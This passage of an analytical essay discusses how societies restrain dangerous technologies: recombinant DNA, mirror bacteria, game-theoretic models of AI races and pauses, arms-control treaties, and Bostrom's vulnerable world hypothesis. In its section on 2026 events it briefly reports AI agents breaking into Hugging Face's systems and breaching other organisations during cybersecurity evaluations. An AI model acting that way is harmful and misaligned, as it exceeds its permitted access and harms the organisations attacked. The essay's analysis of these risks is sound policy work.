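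They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. This matters because a company that expects a rule to change may try to influence the change. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), which covers only learning through use, recommends a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota.

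The worst case covers only what the company might know or want, so the regulator still sets the cap using her own estimate of how dangerous the technology is. In the example, a regulator who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of harm should allow about 67 percent of the economy to use the technology at first, while one who thinks the chance is 30 percent should allow none. The guarantee therefore does not resolve the deep uncertainty about probabilities, and a modest disagreement about the chance of harm can determine whether any initial use is allowed.

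Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and how anyone would enforce them. They say the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not done significant harm and people have learned a lot from building them. This is reasonable evidence about the systems companies have built since then, but weaker evidence about existential risk, because a danger that appears only at a higher level of ability would not have shown up yet.

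### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that a modified strain might escape and spread resistance to antibiotics, or carry genes from viruses that cause tumours. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they knew more about the hazards.

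About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger. The precautions included physical barriers and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed that nobody should do the most dangerous experiments yet. The National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

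Evidence then came in fairly quickly. Specialists at a 1977 meeting concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. Government scientists also exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing the guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. From 1982, patients could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria.

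The biologists limited their use of the technology to the experiments that would teach them most, in conditions where they could destroy the bacteria afterwards. The case also shows that early restrictions don't have to become permanent. But this technology had eager users from the start, with strong reasons to collect evidence and ask for looser rules. A restriction on a technology that few people want might last much longer, whether or not the danger is real.

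Nobody can tell from the outcome whether the precautions prevented a disaster. Suppose one person thinks the experiments had a 1 percent chance of causing an epidemic without the rules and no chance with them, while another thinks they were always harmless. Both would have predicted that no epidemic would occur under the rules. Later experiments and decades of work under looser rules are better evidence, and they suggest that most of the early work was safe. They don't show that the 1974 letter was a mistake, because the scientists who wrote it didn't have that evidence.

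It is just as hard to judge what politicians would have done if scientists had not spoken up about recombinant DNA. Members of Congress proposed several laws on it in 1977, and none passed. Scientists may have avoided a harsher law by regulating themselves first, but they may also have frightened politicians who would otherwise have ignored the subject.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have the reversed form of every such molecule. No mirror organism exists, and creating one is probably at least a decade away. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating one. They included researchers who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and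 most of the group had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) base their warning on the fact that living things often recognise molecules by their shape. Immune systems might therefore fail to notice mirror bacteria or respond strongly enough. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might not be able to digest them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They don't expect medicines or resistant crops to be enough, because nobody could deploy them throughout the natural world.

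Parts of this argument are uncertain. British scientific advisers have noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium avoid immune defences but also make ordinary cells harder to infect, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"). No mirror bacterium exists, so nobody can settle the question by observing one.

Researchers can still learn much without creating a mirror bacterium. They can study how single mirror molecules interact with the immune system, and experiments already show that mirror proteins often fail to trigger antibodies. Gans's model favours waiting here, because this research resembles the laboratory learning it describes and releasing the organism would be irreversible. Adamala and colleagues recommend banning attempts to create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would be safe. They would allow work on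 mirror molecules for medicines and most research on synthetic cells.

A compromise like the one at Asilomar would be much riskier for mirror bacteria. Scientists could design them to need a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and someone could deliberately remove it once the organism existed. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, think rules that adapt as the danger develops would give little protection, because there are few reliable warning signs. Containment might also become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. The safest policy may be to prohibit the final step of creating the bacteria.

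The case for prohibition also depends on people giving up little. Adamala and colleagues say other methods can make the useful mirror molecules. Suppose mirror bacteria would nonetheless bring benefits worth $100 billion, and that a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity (about 800 million people). At Jones's value of $10 million a life, creating the bacteria would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster were below one in 80,000. At a tenth of that value, the limit is one in 8,000. The risk would be that low only if the British advisers' doubts amounted to near certainty.

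This arithmetic is persuasive only if the estimate of the benefits is roughly right. Collingridge's dilemma applies to benefits as well as harms, and scientists in 1974 could not have listed everything that recombinant DNA would make possible. A rule that prohibited every technology that could conceivably cause a catastrophe and had no proven use would stop a lot of valuable research early. Mirror bacteria are a stronger candidate for prohibition than most technologies because their dangers follow from a specific mechanism and alternatives already work for some of the proposed uses.

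The timing is also unusually favourable. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research organisation, contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which already existed and gave their owners a strategic advantage by the time experts raised the alarm. No industry depends on mirror bacteria, so stopping their development now would cause little disruption. Stopping will probably become harder as research on mirror molecules and synthetic cells removes the technical obstacles to making them.

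By late 2026, the response was mostly meetings and recommendations. Scientists had discussed the warning at conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, most recently on 28 September. The Carnegie Endowment, which has set up an international group to propose policies, quotes the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers as concluding that creating mirror life "could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity". Adamala and colleagues had asked research funders to declare that they would not support attempts to create mirror bacteria. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* also called for companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. But in August the research organisation RAND still saw no concerted effort to govern the field, according to Society Speaks' *Mirror Biology Research* (2026).

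Early warnings can also do harm. In an interview published by Stanford (2024), one of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria worried that the warning might add to a general fear of biotechnology. If that fear held back vaccines or useful work on synthetic cells, even a sound policy on mirror bacteria could make the world less safe.

The case of mirror life shows that scientists can identify a possible catastrophe and oppose one of their own research goals before anyone has much to lose by stopping. It doesn't yet show that early warnings work. Nobody expected a mirror bacterium by 2026, so its absence is no evidence that the warning has had any effect. If there is still none in 2045, the reason might be restraint, technical difficulty or lack of interest. Researchers could compare grant applications and laboratory plans from before and after December 2024 to see whether scientists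 changed their research, but they would learn much less about anyone working in secret, who could cause the same catastrophe.

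## How other developers and states respond to restraint

The effect of most restraint depends on what others do next. A ban on mirror bacteria, for example, would protect nobody if a laboratory outside its reach built them anyway. Some reactions can leave the world in more danger than before. Rivals may hurry to take the lead, or a single dissenter may go ahead with something everyone else thinks too dangerous. The inputs to a technology may accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden advance afterwards. If policy makes a technology safer, people may use it more boldly.

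### Why competitors cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so if e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

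Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

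s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this is above 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being careless.

Knowledge changes the risk of disaster. The table shows this risk when e is 1 and μ is 2, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
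| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risk. If every team's capability is public, the leader takes as much risk as it needs to stay ahead of the second team, so a close race is very dangerous.

Extra teams can also make the race safer. If teams know only their own capability, and skill matters much more than corner-cutting for winning, a larger field makes it less likely that a weak and reckless team wins. In the model, when enmity between teams is 0.5 and the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting (μ) is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

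The finding that knowledge is dangerous depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model of two states, the chance of winning is

e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is now the constant 2.718, k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of half a point gives a 62 percent chance of winning if m is 1, and more than 99 percent if m is 10. Unless small leads are very decisive, the race is safer when both states' capabilities are public than when each knows only its own. The states often discover that they are far apart, and then they compete less.

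Better information might have slowed the race to build the atomic bomb. The American government pressed on with the Manhattan Project partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein, who had urged the government to act, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, they together devote less of it to safety and more to speed. Above a certain number of companies, they race even though each expects to be worse off if anyone succeeds. Mergers could therefore make the race safer in some conditions, contrary to what competition regulators usually assume about mergers.

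A leader that slows down also lets others catch up, which can raise or lower the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between rival states over a risky technology. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is too far behind to win by cutting corners on safety, the follower waits until it has drawn level before using the technology. Letting it catch up then raises the risk. If the rivals are bitter enemies and the follower is fairly close, it cuts corners while it is behind and becomes more careful once it has caught up, so letting it catch up lowers the risk.

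*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players chose unsafe development more often when they fell behind. They played a few rounds of a simplified game, so the result modestly supports the claim about followers but provides no evidence about how governments would behave.

### When competitors would slow down together

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why such coordination is hard.

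In one model, two companies can each permanently stop developing a technology at any time. If the danger is great enough, each wants to stop as long as the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends at a definite level of technology. But both may keep going until disaster is certain if news of a stop travels slowly, or if each thinks the other is quite likely never to stop.

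Faster detection can delay a halt when two companies trust each other only moderately. Each may wait to confirm that the other has stopped, whereas with slower detection both would have stopped immediately.

These results only seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found information dangerous, because the two concern different information. Knowing that a rival has stopped is useful, but knowing that it was close behind may be harmful. Inspectors who could confirm that a rival had stopped would usually also learn how close it had been.

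*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research steadily raises the safe level of capability, at a fraction g of a company's maximum speed. If either company goes beyond the safe level, both face a hazard. Progress raises a company's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. If the hazard beyond the safe level is constant, there are three cases.

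- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain a safe pace.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing for ever is no longer worthwhile for either company, and they can keep to the safe pace.

Suppose α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent, and safety advances at half of full speed. The two limits are then 5 and 10 percent a year. Companies facing a hazard of 4 percent a year would race, although this gives a one in three chance of catastrophe within ten years. In the model they care only about the profits they would lose. The more they also cared about people's lives, the lower the hazard at which they would slow down.

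Between the two limits, secrecy can destroy cooperation. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a company could build up a lead before its rival noticed. The companies then keep to the safe pace only if the delay between building and releasing a model is short enough.

### One dissenter is enough

A technology can escape restraint even if nobody is racing. Suppose five laboratories have each found a way to make a virus more dangerous, and that publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each laboratory wants what is best for the world, but each has a 10 percent chance of misjudging the matter. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

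1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 percent

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The laboratory that acts is the one that most underestimates the harm, so its decision is a poor guide to what the five laboratories collectively know. The EA Forum's entry on the curse gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example, and suggests that a single nation might one day decide alone to start altering the climate.

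Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. If the five laboratories voted and followed the majority, the chance of publication would fall to less than 1 percent. Giving every laboratory a veto would lower it further, but would also make it easier to block beneficial publications. If each laboratory had a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to one, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one laboratory blocked it.

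*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the consensus have often been right, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit history doesn't clearly support their principle of conformity. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to every disputed invention, but a weaker one where a mistake could kill everyone, because history contains no such mistakes to weigh against the successes.

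The 41 percent figure is also correct only if the laboratories' errors are independent. If the laboratories all relied on the same flawed risk assessment, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance that at least one published could be close to 10 percent.

In this example, a rule that bound only four of the five laboratories would still lower the chance of publication from 41 percent to 10 percent. In a race, the same rule might encourage the fifth to go faster. A policymaker therefore needs to know whether those outside the rule are competing with those inside it or simply disagree with them.

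### What accumulates during a pause

An overhang is a stock of unused inputs that builds up while a technology stands still and allows faster progress when work resumes. For AI, the main input is computing power.

In Gan's models, computing power quadruples each year, which doubles the speed of research. Development that would take 18 months without a pause takes about 11 months after a one-year pause, and six and a half after a two-year pause. So a one-year pause delays completion by only about five months. If computing power stopped growing during the pause, the delay would be the full year.

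The size of the overhang depends on whether companies keep buying chips during a pause. They order chips and build data centres years ahead, and they need them to run existing models for customers, so a short pause might hardly slow their purchases. A long pause would reduce the profit they could expect from more hardware. Gan treats the growth of computing power as fixed but acknowledges that slowing development could change the incentive to invest. A pause would also delay the many improvements in method that researchers discover by training large models.

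The history of nuclear testing supports the worry about overhang. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and exploded more than fifty devices in about two months, including the most powerful bomb ever tested. Its laboratories had kept designing weapons during the moratorium, so it had many designs ready to test.

The early pause on recombinant DNA research was not followed by a surge like the one that followed the moratorium on nuclear testing. Biologists could stockpile little during the pause, because they gained skill with the new methods mainly by using them. AI resembles nuclear testing in that chips keep accumulating during a pause, but it resembles biology to the extent that researchers must build one model to learn how to build the next.

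### Safer technology and bolder use

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the expected reduction in deaths. Later studies have mostly found a smaller effect. Stafford and colleagues find that this kind of reaction, called risk compensation, can make a dangerous technology race worse.

Suppose a state can choose between two versions of a weapon. The cautious version gives it a 50 percent chance of winning a race and carries a 2 percent risk of disaster if it wins. The bold version gives it a 65 percent chance of winning but carries a 40 percent risk of disaster if it wins. The chance of winning without disaster is 0.50 × 0.98 = 0.49 with the cautious version and 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39 with the bold one, so a state that cares only about winning safely chooses the cautious version.

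Safety researchers now make the bold version safer. Once its risk drops below about 25 percent, the bold version is worth more than 0.49 and the state switches to it. The risk the state runs then jumps from 2 percent to almost 25 percent. Further research lowers that risk again, but it returns to its original level only when the bold version's risk falls to 2 percent.

Safety research can reduce risk more between bitter enemies than between milder rivals. If the state values a cautious rival's safe victory half as much as its own, it won't switch to the bold version until that version's risk falls to about 13 percent, so research that cuts the risk from 20 to 15 percent achieves nothing. Between bitter enemies the same research helps immediately, because the state is already using the bold version. Stafford and colleagues find this pattern in their model too, although greater enmity never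 makes the race itself safer.

Risk compensation also follows from the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. With the rates used above, companies can keep to the safe pace if exceeding it carries a hazard of 12 percent a year. If safety research cuts that hazard to 4 percent, they race, and the hazard they face rises from zero to 4 percent. But safety research that raises the safe level of capability more quickly makes racing less attractive, because the safe pace is then closer to full speed. If safety advanced at four-fifths of full speed instead of half, the limits would fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2 and 4 percent, and a hazard of 6 percent would be enough to discourage perpetual racing.

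Funders of safety research could therefore favour work that lets developers advance safely over work that makes reckless development more survivable. The distinction is hard to apply, because a method for controlling misbehaving AI might do both.

### When only one country holds back

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes four situations between two states that could develop superintelligence. If both think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest. If both fear the other's victory more than catastrophe, they race. Between these extremes, both may prefer a joint pause but fear pausing first, or the leader may pause while the follower races.

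In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates that if a leading country halts completely and a follower six months behind doesn't, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. It takes this long because 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, meaning methods it picks up from the leader. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research.

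If the speeds of research and copying stay constant, the time to catch up is

T = ln(1 + u)/δ

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader halts. The six and 12 months are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan works backwards from them to find how much the follower must be copying. If the follower were really advancing by its own research, it would catch up sooner.

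In this scenario, some limits that make the leader's own AI safer raise the risk for the world. The table gives the probability of a catastrophe caused by either country. The middle column is for the case where all danger ends when the first country finishes developing its AI, perhaps because that AI can protect everyone. The last column is for the case where the second country's development remains dangerous until it finishes too.

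| Leader's policy while the follower races | Danger ends with the first to finish | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for development, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |

The last two policies make the leader's own AI safer. The ceiling lowers that AI's risk of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the rule about older models lowers it to 68 percent. But both policies slow the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous. The follower then catches up, and two highly capable and poorly understood systems run at once.

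The last column is a serious qualification, because the pause's large benefit depends on the leader's success ending the danger from everyone else. Gan assumes this without deriving it.

### An agreement with a time limit

If both countries pause for 12 months and continue safety research, Gan's risk falls to 27 percent. If they pause for 24 months, it falls to 7 percent. Both figures again depend on the assumption that the first to finish ends the danger. A joint pause can last longer than a pause by one country because neither country falls behind the other, but each could gain by advancing in secret.

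Gan represents this choice with made-up payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it alone advances without an answer from the other, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country that cheats and is caught in time ends up in the race. To make cheating no better than complying, the chance of catching it has to be p, where

1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) = 2.5

so p is about 32 percent. This is a low standard. An agreement could satisfy it even though a country that did cheat would succeed about two times in three. A government worried about extinction might want much better odds.

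Inspectors also have to detect a secret programme before it catches up. Computing power grows during the pause, so the later a secret programme starts, the faster it could close the same gap. In the example, the follower would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. When inspectors have less time, they need more intensive monitoring, which costs both countries more. Once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, the necessary monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement.

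At half the monitoring cost, cooperation holds until at least month 31.8. The game doesn't apply after that, because the leader would end its planned 36-month pause on schedule before the follower could catch up. At twice the original cost, the countries never agree. Committing the follower to as much safety research as the leader makes cooperation more valuable, which extends the original limit to 25.5 months.

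These dates illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Gan says that no evidence guides the values the countries place on survival and control. The results are also sensitive to the other inputs:

- If the leader needs two months to restart, the limit falls from 18.9 months to 10.9.
- If the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, and copies nothing, it catches up in 4.4 months and cooperation is impossible from the start at the original monitoring cost.
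- If governments faced the catastrophe risks in Gan's own scenario, cooperation would be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheat win than restart, and so could not deter cheating.

The more robust result is that a visible gap in ability can stay the same while the time to respond shrinks. This matters for Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for the United States and China to pause for five years from 2035. A pause that long would need either monitoring that became faster or cheaper over time, or a limit on the growth of computing power.

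*The IAEA Solution* describes a different bargain, in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides want to keep the agreement even without outside enforcement. But if the shared knowledge speeds up the follower's forbidden work, it shortens the time available to respond to cheating.

### Biological weapons and the ozone layer

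The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development and stockpiling worldwide, but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside an apparently civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments had no detailed account of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

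According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet biologists said that fear of the United States catching up had encouraged them to put performance ahead of safety. The United States had in fact stopped its biological weapons programme, but the Soviet Union was not reassured because it could not verify this. The case shows that a state can break an unverified agreement on a large scale for many years. It doesn't show that the Biological Weapons Convention made things worse, since the Soviet Union might have built its programme without it, and the ban may have discouraged other countries.

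The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, worked much better. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The treaty restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it and gave poorer countries money to help them comply. Manufacturers also developed substitutes. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's view that environmental treaties succeed when their terms make it worthwhile to join and comply.

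Some factories still broke the ban. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions had fallen again by 2019. The cheating delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, which fits Bostrom's view that imperfect enforcement can be good enough for such chemicals.

Restraining refrigerant production was also easier because no country could win a decisive advantage by making more than its rivals. AI offers both commercial and military advantages. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a particular weapon. A treaty on AI would have to restrain a dangerous part of a technology that nearly every industry uses, rather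 than phase out one family of chemicals.

### AI companies and governments in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The racing models make this decision understandable, since a company with no lead loses its position as soon as it stops. But Armstrong and colleagues find that the danger is greatest in a close race, so the new policy removes the promise when it would matter most.

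Companies did pause later in the year, after their own accidents. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). After its models breached three organisations during tests, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After a further incident in September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026), postponed a planned release.

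Companies will accept some delay even in a close race. However, an AI that attacks other organisations exposes its developer to lawsuits and lost customers, which gives the developer a selfish reason to pause. Pauses in such cases are therefore weaker evidence about how companies would treat a danger that fell mainly on everyone else.

There is little evidence of how rivals reacted to the company's pause. Anthropic released a new model on 22 September and Google announced one on 30 September, but both had presumably been in preparation for months. To find out whether the pause made rivals hurry, researchers would need to compare their internal training and release schedules from before and after it.

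On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis and Elon Musk also voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the American government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

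Altman's reply is the kind of reciprocity that the more hopeful models predict, but the promise was easy to make, because admitting evaluators doesn't by itself slow anyone down. Admitting them may become more useful later, if they can confirm to each company that the others have slowed. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and one large company that keeps going could lead the others to give up on slowing down.

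On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), applies a model of racing companies to the accord. In the model, companies race because of impatience, the risk each company imposes on others, and the contest to be first. Controls and auditors don't directly change any of these incentives, though auditors might help companies trust one another.

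Opponents of stricter American rules still often cite fear of China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the Trump administration, among others, cites the danger of losing ground to competitors, and warns that this reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that abandoning regulation to win the race would fail even as a security policy, because in the long run it could produce AI systems that no country fully controls. This argument is strong if the rival would slow down too. If the rival would race regardless, regulation at home might still reduce the total danger, but Gan's table shows that this depends on the kind of regulation.

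*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular discussions, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the announcement set no limit on development and provided for no inspections, so the agreement would not help either government find out whether the other had slowed down.

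## When restriction creates existential risk of its own

An authority strong enough to restrain everyone developing a dangerous technology could itself ruin humanity's future, and the people who set it up might be unable to undo their mistake. Yet such an authority is the obvious remedy if rivals won't restrain themselves and can't check on one another. It could also stop a lone laboratory that ignores everyone else's judgement.

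### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back once it has drawn it.

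A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Physicists could not keep the secret for long, because they would have to explain the danger to persuade their colleagues not to publish. Governments could not confiscate all the glass, metal and batteries. Very few people would want to destroy a city, but among billions there would probably be hundreds.

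The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
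- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability, three of which are relevant here. In Type 1, destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can cause it, as with the glass and battery bomb. In Type 2a, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause destruction. For example, if missile submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War, each superpower might have expected to win by striking first. In Type 2b, many people each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as would happen if greenhouse gases warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of three.

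Type 0 is an accident that would happen even if everyone cooperated. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of about six megatons and got fifteen, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. If it had been physically possible to ignite the atmosphere, a similar mistake about that risk before the first atomic test might have ended life on Earth.

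### Why the argument leads to surveillance

Restricting technology is one of four ways Bostrom considers to protect a vulnerable world. Halting it altogether is unrealistic, and a permanent halt would be an existential catastrophe by his definition. He does favour slowing particularly dangerous lines of research, but this doesn't help once a technology that destroys civilisation by default has been invented.

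Changing people's motives also achieves little against Type 1 dangers. Suppose 8,000 people, about one in a million, would use a new weapon. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, so suppose the number is between 1 and 10,000 and is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, or between 4,000 and 8,000. Halving the number of willing attackers then prevents the disaster only if it would take between 4,000 and 8,000 of them, which has a probability of about 7.5 percent. Bostrom's rough estimate is 5 or 10 percent.

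This leaves much stronger policing, which deals with individuals, and much stronger global governance, which deals with states. To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person per year, which is less than 1 percent of world output.

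He thinks that after the destruction of a few cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. Even keeping to that ratio would require a system that wrongly accuses only about one innocent person in 10,000.

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He claims that only greatly expanded policing and global governance would give civilisation a general ability to survive black balls. This is a reason to develop such policing and governance, but he leaves open whether other considerations outweigh it. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers well known.

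He also counts as devastation any event that kills 15 percent of humanity or more than halves world output for over a decade. Humanity might well recover from losing 1.2 billion people, but not from a permanent tyranny. Someone who aims only to minimise existential risk therefore has less reason to risk tyranny to prevent such disasters than someone who wants to prevent them for their own sake.

### How safe the regime would have to be

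Suppose the hazard rate would be 0.2 percent a year for the next century, and a strict worldwide regime would cut it to 0.05 percent. Let q be the chance that the regime itself causes a permanent catastrophe. Without the regime, the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe is e^(−0.2), or 81.9 percent. With it, the probability is (1 − q) × e^(−0.05), or 95.1 percent multiplied by (1 − q). The regime makes the world safer if

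q < 1 − e^(−0.15)

which is about 14 percent.

The limit depends heavily on how dangerous the world would be without the regime. The table assumes that the regime always removes three-quarters of the hazard. The first two rows use the hazard rates implied by the extinction forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

| Hazard rate without the regime | Hazard rate with the regime | Highest acceptable q |
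|---|---|---|
| 0.013% a year (superforecasters) | 0.003% | 1.0% |
| 0.08% a year (experts) | 0.02% | 5.8% |
| 0.2% a year | 0.05% | 13.9% |
| 1% a year | 0.25% | 52.8% |

A regime with a 3 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny would make the world safer if the experts are right, and more dangerous if the superforecasters are right. The acceptable chance of tyranny also depends on how much of the danger the regime removes. At a hazard rate of 0.2 percent, a regime that removed only a quarter of the danger would need a chance of tyranny below 5 percent. Even a regime that removed all of the danger would not be worth having if that chance were above 18 percent.

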